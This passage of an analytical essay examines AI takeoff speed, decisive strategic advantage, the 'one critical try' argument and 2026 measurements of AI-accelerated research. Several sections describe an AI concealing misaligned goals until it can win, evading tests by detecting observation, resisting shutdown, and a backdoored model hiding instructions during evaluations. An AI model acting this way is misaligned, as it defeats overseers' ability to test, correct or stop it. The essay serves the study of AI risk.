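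The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more systematic case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the claim of long, accelerating growth needs strong evidence, that its defenders haven't supplied it, and that much of the existing evidence points against the claim. Good ideas get harder to find. For example, keeping up the historical doubling of chip density takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess. A process with several parts also can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If AI made nine tenths of research instantaneous and left the other tenth unchanged, research would go only ten times faster.

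These are good reasons to expect recalcitrance to rise, but an explosion could still happen if optimization power rises faster. Suppose better software makes each AI smarter and also lets more copies run on the same computers, so that optimization power grows with the square of intelligence. If recalcitrance grows with the square root of intelligence, the rate of improvement is proportional to *I* to the power 1.5, and the curve still goes to infinity in a finite time. Thorstad's evidence also comes from human researchers, whose brains did not improve as their problems got harder, a limit that Yudkowsky expected AI to escape. The disagreement therefore depends on whether optimization power or recalcitrance rises faster once AI does the research. Nobody had measured this in 2014, and arguments from evolution or chip factories could not settle it.

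### From a lead to control

A fast takeoff matters to everyone else because it could let the leading system turn a head start into control. Bostrom found gaps of a few months to a few years between competitors in past technology races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik.

Suppose two AI projects begin takeoff six months apart and take equally long to complete it. If takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes more than five months before its rival begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the leader is only 5% of the way through when its rival begins, and the two compete for the next nine and a half years. A six-month lead makes the leader's system 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, 64 times if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times if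 it doubles every week.

In Bostrom's account, a large enough lead is a decisive strategic advantage, which its holder could use to form a singleton. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its position. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. Bostrom thought some holders of such an advantage might not use it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not conquer the world. But a human government has to worry about casualties, dissent and the chance of failure. An AI might not share these concerns, and might accept an even chance of destruction for an even chance of controlling everything.

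Grace's discussion guide estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That is a little over 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years at one doubling a year, or about three months at one a week. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output. Others replied that the team would not need to outproduce everyone, because it might only have to overpower the world's armies or steal what it could not make.

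Participants in Grace's discussion also argued over the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred soldiers defeated states of millions. The Spaniards won with help from disease and large numbers of local allies, not by weapons alone. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. This is a fair reply, but it makes the AI's advantage depend on politics as well as intelligence.

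In Christiano's view, whether a lead in AI would turn into control depended almost entirely on how fast capability changed. He thought a wealthy AI company was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize anyone else's, and he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without a very fast change. But he agreed with Bostrom that such a change would probably produce a decisive advantage, particularly if it took the world by surprise.

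### The 2008 debate about local growth

The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar argument against Yudkowsky in late 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson did not deny that AI could transform growth. According to Yudkowsky, he had predicted a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. But he doubted that growth would be local, with a single team suddenly outgrowing everyone else. The researcher Ben Garfinkel later criticised that picture as the "brain in a box".

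Hanson based his argument on earlier accelerations in economic growth. He estimated that farming economies doubled about every thousand years and industrial ones about every fifteen. Although these changes were enormous, the first villages to farm didn't take over the world, because their neighbours copied them, traded with them or hired people who knew how to farm. Hanson expected AI to spread in the same way. He thought intelligence comes from a lot of accumulated knowledge and many useful parts, so any one team would get most of what it needed from others.

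Yudkowsky replied by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are bigger but have much the same design, and the difference let humans go to the moon while chimpanzees got no share of the gains. He thought a few insights about the design of minds could matter as much as that difference. He also doubted that AI projects could easily trade improvements, since a part of one mind might be useless in another with a different design.

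Both sides can cite later evidence. A small number of general methods carried AI much further than most people in 2008 expected, as Yudkowsky's view suggested. But those methods needed vast amounts of data and hardware, and competing companies copied them from one another, often within months. That is fast enough to keep rivals close in a ten-year takeoff but not in a two-week one, so Hanson's argument works best if we already think takeoff will be slow enough for ideas to spread.

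### Concealment before the takeover

Even an AI that improves very quickly starts out weak, and its makers could switch it off then if they knew its goals were wrong. Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn explains why they might not know. A misaligned AI that understands its position has a reason to behave well while people can still stop it, because good behaviour gets it released, trusted and given resources. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer has that reason and acts on its real goals.

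A misaligned AI that can tell when people are watching undermines the obvious safety test, which is to confine the AI and watch what it does. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a system is misaligned. If a misaligned system would slip up in 5% of tests, 100 clean tests reduce that chance to about 0.6%. But if a misaligned system knows when it is being watched and never slips up, we would see 100 clean tests whether or not the system is misaligned, so the chance is still 50%.

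One objection to Bostrom's argument is that it requires an AI to become good at deception before it ever tries it badly. If abilities grow gradually, AIs should lie clumsily before they lie well, and their failures would warn people. Bostrom's defenders can answer that a fast takeoff would leave little time between these stages. Carlsmith also warned that developers who penalise the lies they catch may see fewer warnings without having fixed the problem.

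None of these steps contains a calendar date. Time in Bostrom's equation runs from the start of takeoff, a lead is the gap between two projects, and an AI has the same reason to hide its goals in 2030 as in 2130. But some of the argument's inputs could change with the date. For example, more rivals might be close behind the leader in a later year, which would make it less likely that one system wins.

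### What the measurements of 2026 show

By late 2026 there was real data on the growth question, because AI was doing a substantial part of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the following year.

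The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure depends partly on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could reasonably conclude that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

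Doubling overall progress takes much more than double the research effort. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's figure; Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Larger training runs also drive progress, so for the overall rate to double, algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, effective labour must have grown by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Because easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

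These numbers are better evidence about optimization power than about recalcitrance, the two terms in Bostrom's equation. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), of the research group Forethought, thinks the evidence strongly supports an earlier date for the full automation of AI research, but only moderately supports an intelligence explosion after that date. Such an explosion requires each gain to make the next one come sooner even if the supply of computers stays fixed. AI is clearly adding a lot of research labour and so speeding up progress, but a shortage of computers for experiments could still cap the speed at several times today's pace.

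Some algorithmic advances also improve results only in larger training runs, so they would stop helping if the runs stopped growing. This makes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone less likely, though Davidson, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), guesses that the effect is small.

Others think METR overestimated how much AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would also buy them more computers for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45, so progress becomes 2.1 times faster if labour alone quadruples or if both inputs grow by a factor of 2.1. Counting the likely growth in computing brings AI's share of the acceleration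 below half. That would make the feedback loop weaker than it looks, since an AI can't quickly build its own chips.

A different reading is that Anthropic caught up on an older improvement. In a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after the METR assessment, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These learn by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning) to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this, since progress sped up on three of its four measures and reasoning models seem to be the cause. This reading doesn't refute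 METR's conclusion, because METR saw internal evidence that outsiders have not, but the public data fit both.

OpenAI's own figures look more dramatic. In November 2026 the company published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

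gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a fairly ordinary explanation for such a break. OpenAI may have struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the steep line should flatten again once that backlog is used up.

Loss also measures only part of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch is that models differ in how well they use longer answers, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och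 kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Broader indices don't show the break either.

All of this makes a takeoff of decades less plausible, but a takeoff of days would require far more acceleration. Doubling the speed of research would compress ten years of progress into five, while compressing it into a week would take a speed-up of more than 500 times. Even Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, reaches superintelligence within a year, which is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. We can't rule out a faster finish, because a curve that goes to infinity in 17 months looks unremarkable for the first six and does most of its rising in the last few days. To tell whether we are on such a curve, we would need to know whether recalcitrance is falling, and there is little evidence about that.

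Faster research also doesn't necessarily give a system control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The first company to speed up also hasn't kept its lead. On nostalgebraist's reading of the public data, OpenAI sped up about a year before Anthropic, led for a while, and then lost the lead. This happened even though acceleration makes being ahead more valuable, since at double the pace a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old rate.

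## The claim that there is one attempt and no retries

Engineers usually make a dangerous technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. Steam boilers burst and aircraft crashed for decades while people learned to build better ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought nobody could learn this way from the first AI able to take control of the world, because if its goals were wrong, people would never get the chance to build a better one.

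A fast takeoff is one reason to think there is one attempt and no retries, but there are others. An AI's victory might be irreversible however slowly it came about. Or developers might learn too little from weak systems to know how a strong one will behave. If the claim rests on either of these reasons, it could hold even if takeoff is slow.

### How the grounds changed

An early version of the claim appears in a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He described a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence, such as the ability to keep improving itself. Someone would have to make that mind "friendly", his word for aligned, on the first try and before anyone less careful got there. He planned for this case because he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely.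 If none came, he wrote, people should be able to switch to making most AIs friendly, with researchers copying one another's successes and society surviving the occasional failure. His claim that there would be only one attempt therefore depended on a fast takeoff.

The same chapter begins a different argument, which applies at any takeoff speed. Yudkowsky warned that an AI might work well throughout development and then cause a disaster once it was smarter than its programmers and could resist their corrections.

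In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that it "looks like we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Reason's review of the book, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, gives the same reason. The argument rests on irreversibility, so it applies once an unfriendly superintelligence exists, whether the machine took days or decades to become superintelligent.

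But a forty-year takeoff would also give people many weaker systems to correct first, and the preface doesn't explain why that wouldn't help. The fable that opens the book comes closer to explaining it. Some sparrows decide to raise an owl to help them build nests, and most of them fly off to look for an egg before anyone knows how to tame an owl. The few who stay behind find it very hard to work out how without an owl to practise on.

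By 2016, Yudkowsky's argument depended less on a fast takeoff. That March, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) replied to a list of Yudkowsky's premises, one of which was that AI might gain capability very rapidly, or reach a large absolute advantage over people, or some mixture of the two. Caplan rejected this premise, saying that Hanson had won his debate with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky still expected a quick takeoff, and said he would be "pretty shocked" if life continued as normal for two years after an AI could pass for human in an hour of unrestricted conversation. But his premise no longer required a fast takeoff, because a large enough advantage would also satisfy it.

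In a talk at Stanford that May, which MIRI's *AI Alignment* transcribes, Yudkowsky compared alignment to building a space probe. Engineers may get only one shot at a probe, because after launch it is too far away to repair. They can design it to accept software updates, but if something breaks its ability to receive them, they have lost the probe. He also said that most people found rapid gains in capability the most controversial part of the argument, but that most of the disasters did not necessarily depend on them.

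The closest thing an AI has to a probe's update system is an off switch, which MIRI had found surprisingly hard to design. Unlike a broken probe, an AI may work against the engineers trying to reach it. For example, if its only goal is to fill a cauldron, it has a reason to prevent anyone from suspending it, because it can't fill the cauldron while suspended. The designers could add a second goal of suspending itself if someone presses a button. But if the AI expects to score higher with the button pressed, it will try to get someone to press it, and if it expects to score lower, it will try to stop them. MIRI's researchers tried a correction that made the two scores exactly equal, but the AI then behaved as if nobody would ever press the button, so it had no reason to keep the button connected.

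In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He wrote that practically all of the real danger came from having to succeed on the "first critical try". A try was critical because of the system's abilities, such as being smart enough to build molecular machinery, or to get onto the internet and pay someone to build it. The definition did not depend on how fast AI developed, though he argued separately that AI would not naturally develop slowly enough for people to react easily. He agreed that developers could learn a lot from weaker systems, but expected that many of the problems of superintelligence would not appear in them.

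His standard for success was low. He said he would accept a powerful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the institute's views, bases the idea of a first critical try on the difference between weak and strong systems. It argues that many problems do not appear at safe levels of ability, so developers will have to solve them without earlier practice and with little time to iterate. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, from the same year, also locates the main difficulty in the gap between the time before an AI could overpower humanity and the time after. In these later texts, mistakes are fatal because they are irreversible, but they are likely because weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones.

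The fast-takeoff explanation of the early estimates fits the 2006 chapter well, because Yudkowsky said there that he would change his strategy if takeoff turned out to be slow. It fits later versions of the one-attempt claim less well, because a slow takeoff would give developers more time to practise on weak systems but would not guarantee that the practice was useful.

### A hundred years and unlimited retries

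Yudkowsky did not think alignment was impossible. In the 2022 list, he wrote that people could solve it if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as science usually does. That names two shortages, time and retries, and he thought that either would be dangerous even without the other:

| | Unlimited safe retries | One critical try |
|---|---|---|
| **Plenty of time** | Solvable, like other hard science | A grave threat to humanity |
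| **A short time limit** | A grave threat to humanity | The situation he thought we were in |

The passage suggests that more time alone would not make people safe, but it does not support the idea that time is irrelevant.

To show how much retries would help, Yudkowsky imagined going back four years whenever an AI destroyed everything. A century would then allow 25 attempts. If each had an independent 90% chance of failing, all 25 would fail only about 7% of the time, even if nobody learned anything between them. But people would learn a great deal, because every failure would rule out an approach that had looked good beforehand.

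Time and retries both provide knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expected the textbook to contain simple ideas that are hard to find, and gave an example from neural networks. For decades, most researchers used a complicated S-shaped function in each artificial neuron, and it passed training signals poorly through many layers. A simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works far better.

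If the problem is a lack of knowledge, more time could partly make up for having no retries, because researchers might find better theories or run more experiments on weak systems. Yudkowsky said that having only one attempt would be a grave threat even without a deadline, but he did not say how much the extra time would help.

His time limit also began only when the first dangerous system became possible. He expected that about two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. That period would be just as short in 2080 as in 2030, but the number of years available to prepare before it starts does depend on the arrival date.

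### The argument in steps

The later versions of the argument come down to four premises:

1. Someone will build an AI that is able to take control of the world.
2. If a misaligned AI takes control, nobody can undo it.
3. Tests on weaker systems do not settle how this AI will behave.
4. Complex engineering rarely works the first time without good tests.

Together these make catastrophe likely, and none of them mentions a date or the length of a takeoff.

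Irreversibility alone does not show how likely a failure is. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith points out that, by definition, nobody gets to learn from an existential catastrophe, whatever its cause. In his example, the first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, since someone who swallows a deadly poison can't learn from the mistake, but we drink anyway because bottled water almost never contains poison. Likewise, a small experiment near a supervolcano might in principle set off an eruption that kills everyone, but the lack of a second chance is no reason to worry if existing evidence makes such an eruption extremely unlikely.

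If nobody can correct a misaligned system, the conditional risk is the chance that the system is misaligned, which could be 1% or 99%.

A lot of ordinary experience supports the premise about engineering. One of Caplan's readers, who had repaired software that corrupted files, hard drives and firmware, observed that the repair always began with some version of restarting the machine and restoring a backup. As far as we know, the universe can't be restarted or restored from a backup.

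But engineers do sometimes succeed without retries. Yudkowsky's own 2006 chapter describes how they check a chip with 155 million transistors, which nobody can patch after manufacture. They use software to prove mathematically that the design does what it should, and a proof with ten billion steps can be as reliable as one with ten. This works because they can state exactly what a correct chip does. Yudkowsky said at Stanford that nobody could write the program for a nice AI even with unlimited computing power, so there was nothing comparable to prove for alignment. The chip example suggests that a first attempt can work, but only once people understand the problem much better than they did then.

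"One attempt" can also mean that one success is enough, which is a separate claim from one failure being final. Carlsmith notes that developers who get the first dangerous AI right may go on to build a more powerful one that they also have to get right. If ten such systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%.

Yudkowsky had seen this problem in 2006. He wrote that people would be doomed if every AI in the world had to be friendly, because anyone who keeps dealing cards eventually deals the ace of clubs. He hoped that the first friendly AI would be powerful enough to protect everyone from the rest. In 2022 he still thought that the first developers to succeed would have to use their AI to stop others from building a misaligned one. A fast takeoff would remove second chances after a failure, but it could also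 make a single success last, because the first system would be far enough ahead of any rival to stop it more easily.

### Whether rehearsals carry over

People have done difficult things on the first try. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which worked because engineers could rehearse in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real thing. Apollo 10 flew a lunar lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface two months before Apollo 11 touched down. AI developers can also rehearse by studying weak systems, running experiments and learning from failures that kill nobody, such as a takeover attempt that they catch. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry about critical tries is that such rehearsals won't teach developers enough, which is a separate claim from there being no second chance.

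Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter illustrates the worry with a story about the US Army, which he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It classified the rest correctly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Testing it properly, on photographs it had never seen, didn't reveal the problem because those photographs had the same flaw.

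In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky described how this could happen with an AI that its programmers reward for making people smile. At first it can only do this by making people happy, so the reward seems to work. After an upgrade it thinks of giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for drugs. After another upgrade it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. By now it also understands that the programmers would change its goal if they knew its plan, so it behaves reassuringly until they can't stop it. Each correction works at the level of ability where the programmers tested it. Yudkowsky compared the upgrades to drawing balls from a new barrel, because no number of draws from the old barrel can show what is in the new one.

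The last stage of this story is Bostrom's treacherous turn, which is also the biggest difference from Apollo. A misaligned AI might behave differently because it has noticed that it is no longer being tested, whereas the moon's gravity was the same in the rehearsal as in the landing.

The barrel comparison is too strong if taken literally. A more capable AI usually has a lot in common with its predecessor, and developers can check whether a fix that worked on one generation still works on the next. If the steps between generations are small, they can do this many times before a system becomes dangerous. These checks provide useful evidence, but they always leave one step untested, from the last system that couldn't take control to the first that could.

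In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky also tried to estimate how many of superintelligence's alignment problems would appear too late. He guessed that deception would appear about as early as the average problem, in which case around half of the problems would appear only after AIs had begun to deceive people. He said he was guessing from ignorance, and the estimate doesn't cover how hard the later problems would be.

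Developers could try to produce these problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thought this might help, but only if they predicted all the important problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on the real problems. MIRI describes a 2024 experiment of roughly this kind, in which Anthropic's researchers trained an AI with secret instructions. The AI hid the instructions during evaluations and clumsily calculated when to lie so that its makers would release it.

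This result supports Carlsmith's point that people can learn from lesser failures, because they learned about a dangerous behaviour from a system too weak to do much harm with it. MIRI worries that some observers see how clumsy such early attempts are and conclude too soon that the behaviour is harmless. Neither point shows whether a fix developed in the laboratory would work on a much more capable system.

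A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 5% if the lessons from weaker systems carry over and 90% if they don't, and that a misaligned system always leads to catastrophe:

| Chance that the lessons carry over | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 81.5% |

Failure is equally irreversible in every row, so two people can agree that there will be no second chance and still estimate the risk very differently.

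### From the date to the state of preparation

If everything depends on one attempt, what matters most is how well people have prepared for it. A space probe works because engineers tested it thoroughly, whatever year it launches. But a space agency can postpone a launch until its engineers are satisfied. No single developer can delay AI that way if a competitor might go ahead anyway, so the arrival date still matters as the deadline for preparation.

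Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could know this deadline. He told Caplan that two years before Fermi oversaw the first reactor, Fermi had thought useful nuclear power was fifty years away. When pressed, Yudkowsky said he seemed to be planning for somewhere between 8 and 40 years, partly because he could do little in less than 8 and would probably have to make new plans after 40 anyway. Someone who expects so little warning has a reason to start preparing immediately without settling on a date.

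Caplan had asked for an unconditional probability of catastrophe with a time frame. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter, but he didn't give one for catastrophe. The no-retries argument could not have produced the probability Caplan wanted, because it doesn't include the chance that AI arrives by a given year or a measure of how prepared people would be by then.

Yudkowsky thought a later deadline would help. At Stanford, he said he would be "ecstatic" to learn that AI was eighty years away, because that would leave a reasonable amount of time to start on the basic theory.

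Yudkowsky's way of judging progress helps explain why he wanted so long. He asked whether anyone could solve a problem with unlimited computing power. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer with no limits could play perfect chess, and it took another 47 years before Deep Blue beat the world champion. Yudkowsky said researchers had not got as far as Shannon on most alignment problems. If someone had reached that stage in 2016 and the rest had taken as long as it did for chess, the work would have lasted until 2063.

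Chess is only one example, and this test may be too strict. Companies have since trained language models to follow instructions fairly well without first working out how to solve the problem with unlimited computing power. MIRI replies that such training changes an AI's surface behavior without deeply instilling the goals its makers want.

If the theory advanced as slowly as Yudkowsky expected, arrival in 2030 or 2050 could look almost equally dangerous, since people would be unprepared for either. Arrival in 2150 might look much safer. MIRI's 2025 introduction similarly limits its pessimism to a time frame, calling the odds of aligning a superintelligence "extraordinarily low" if someone builds it within the next decade.

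## What more years before arrival could change

The main alternative to the fast-takeoff explanation is that alignment looked so hard that a few more decades would hardly help. Suppose forty extra years of research lower *m*, the chance that the first dangerous system is misaligned, only from 0.95 to 0.90. With ρ at 0.3, the conditional risk falls from 0.88 to 0.84 if a fast takeoff is likely (*s* = 0.9), and from 0.42 to 0.40 if it is unlikely (*s* = 0.2). The arrival date hardly affects the risk in either case, so takeoff speed would not explain why the estimates were independent of it.

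Anyone who believes this must think both that *m* is high and that research barely lowers it. The early writers argued at length that *m* was high. They said much less about how far research could lower it, but what they said suggests they thought research could help a good deal.

### Misalignment by default

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so nobody can assume that a superintelligence will become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. In Betz's reconstruction, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis supplies the premise that almost any final goal would give a superintelligence a reason to acquire resources.

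Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, explain why an AI could kill people without malice. People need scarce resources to survive, and an AI might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some other purpose.

Developers could avoid this by giving the AI the right goals, but the same paper describes human values as extremely complicated, in ways that people can't see by looking inward. Copying today's values exactly would not be enough, because an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But most random changes to a set of values make it worse, so developers would also have to specify how the AI's values should change.

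The AI would then have to keep those goals while rewriting itself, perhaps through a million changes. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals, the chance of at least one corrupting them would be about 63%. This is why Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted strong guarantees about an AI's motives. They expected a friendly AI to help protect its own goals, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. But a misaligned AI would have the same reason to refuse correction.

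These arguments show that misalignment is possible and that many goals would be dangerous, but they don't establish how likely misalignment is. Developers don't choose goals at random, and an AI that learns from human writing will know a lot about what people value, though it might still not care about those values.

None of these arguments depends on a date, but "by default" means "if nobody has solved the problem". Bostrom made a similar qualification in an interview. According to Miles in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he thought catastrophe was the likelier outcome "as it stands". Suppose a system has a 95% chance of being misaligned without a solution and a 5% chance with one. If the solution has a 10% chance of being ready in time, the chance of misalignment, *m*, is 0.86. If it has a 60% chance, *m* is 0.41. The arguments for misalignment by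 default support the 95% figure, but they don't establish how likely a solution is by any particular year.

Yudkowsky and colleagues thought people could affect the outcome. They expected that learning how to reduce the risk would become easier as advanced AI got closer. For the years before that, they favoured work whose benefits would compound. A research field that doubles in size every ten years, for example, does five times as much work in its first forty years as in its first twenty.

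### Research that has to happen in order

That calculation assumes that more researchers produce proportionally more progress. Yudkowsky doubted this for alignment, which he thought needed a long series of insights, each building on the last.

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* ("FAI" is friendly AI), Yudkowsky (2013) tentatively argued that slower growth would be good news. He thought the most likely reason for failure was that a theory of how an AI could improve itself without losing its goals required many successive steps. Unfriendly AI seemed to him easier to assemble from separate pieces that many people could work on at once, and it probably also benefited more from computing power.

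Suppose that the theory needs 25 results, one after another, and each takes a year however many people work on it. Building an unfriendly AI takes 100,000 years of work, which any number of researchers can share. With 4,000 AI researchers, both projects take 25 years. If a richer economy doubles the number of researchers in both fields, the AI arrives after 12.5 years, when the theory is only half finished. If a poorer economy halves both numbers, the AI takes 50 years, and the theory is ready 25 years before it. A reply to Yudkowsky, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, describes the same worry, that safety research would be at a disadvantage in a faster-paced economy.

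Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer the deadline to fall in 2055 rather than 2035. He asked whether a good person should turn down chances to speed up economic growth, but he did not propose deliberately slowing the economy, which he thought would achieve little and could be risky.

His readers disagreed with him on several grounds in the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*:

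- Slower growth might slow both kinds of research equally, which would only postpone the race.
- Institutions such as peer review already help many people share work that looks sequential. Since safety research had so little money, it might also gain more from extra funding than the chip industry would.
- People in a stagnant economy might take more technological risks to get growth back, and might be less willing to cooperate or to listen to warnings.
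- The argument needs many separate claims to be true at once. One critic put the chance of all of them below 1%.

In response to the last point, Yudkowsky said that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough supposed requirements for it. Someone could have done this for the moon landing, even though some of the requirements would have turned out unnecessary.

The first objection seems stronger, partly because Yudkowsky, Shulman and others had written three years earlier that they suspected AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight. If so, AI research would also depend on ideas that extra staff can't hurry, and faster economic growth would bring AI's arrival forward by less than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. But this is an objection to slowing the economy, and extra years gained in some other way could still be valuable.

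### Institutions and the order of inventions

Extra years help only if people use them to prepare. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped society would get better at forecasting, combining expert opinions and recognising its own biases. They also wanted countries to learn to cooperate on AI, because the competitor that gave up the most safety for speed might win an arms race. They doubted that a treaty restricting AI would work, since the benefits of breaking it would be so large.

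Bostrom was more interested in the order in which technologies arrive. His principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies. On this view, two worlds could both reach superintelligence in 2060 and face very different risks, because people in only one of them had worked out how to control it before it arrived.

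A single technology can be both dangerous and protective. Improving human intelligence might bring superintelligence sooner, but it might also produce people better able to solve the control problem. Another example is brain emulation, which copies the workings of a human brain in software. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another discussion in Grace's series on the book, Bostrom thought developing emulations before AI would probably make the first transition safer. But people might then face a second transition, from emulations to AI, so he was unsure about the overall effect.

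Betz also finds an argument in the book for starting AI research early. Society will prepare seriously only once it takes superintelligence seriously, which won't happen until a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier has less existing technology to build on, so it takes longer. Suppose a project that starts in 2020 needs 40 years, while one that starts in 2050 needs only 15. The second project finishes five years later, in 2065, but leaves only 15 years for serious preparation instead of 40.

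If this is right, the arrival date is a poor measure of preparation, because little preparation happens in decades when nobody takes the problem seriously. But the argument still depends on the assumption that more time to prepare is better.

### Hardware overhang

Later arrival could also make takeoff faster. Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman argued this in an October 2010 talk, which *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises. Their argument depends on whether hardware or software is limiting AI progress.

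If the obstacle is hardware, someone will build human-level AI as soon as a large project can afford a computer to run it. The project will have little computing power to spare, so an intelligence explosion can grow only as fast as people add hardware. If the obstacle is software, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time someone finds them, there will be enough hardware to run many copies of the AI, or much faster versions. Bostrom cited this surplus, known as hardware overhang, as a reason to expect rapid improvement. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a project that could afford to run one copy in 2040 could afford about a thousand in 2060 and a million in 2080.

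Sandberg and Shulman therefore found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. They pointed out that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI, which suggested that software might be the obstacle. They suspected that some research has to happen in order, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten.

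They thought a late, sharp takeoff would be dangerous. After decades of disappointment, few people would be ready for it, and there would be little time to make the AI safe. Governments would have little reason to maintain expensive protections against something that seemed unlikely. They suggested that if we expected such a takeoff, we might try to remove the software obstacles now or develop brain emulation sooner. This is the clearest early argument for preferring that AI arrive sooner.

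Some readers of Bostrom's book doubted that an overhang would matter much. One participant in *Superintelligence 6* thought a new AI might earn or steal much more computing power than its makers had if nine men built it in a basement, but not if it came from a government-funded project that could already buy what it needed. However, training a modern AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company can run many copies as soon as training ends. That gives a leading project some of the benefits of an overhang even when hardware is the obstacle.

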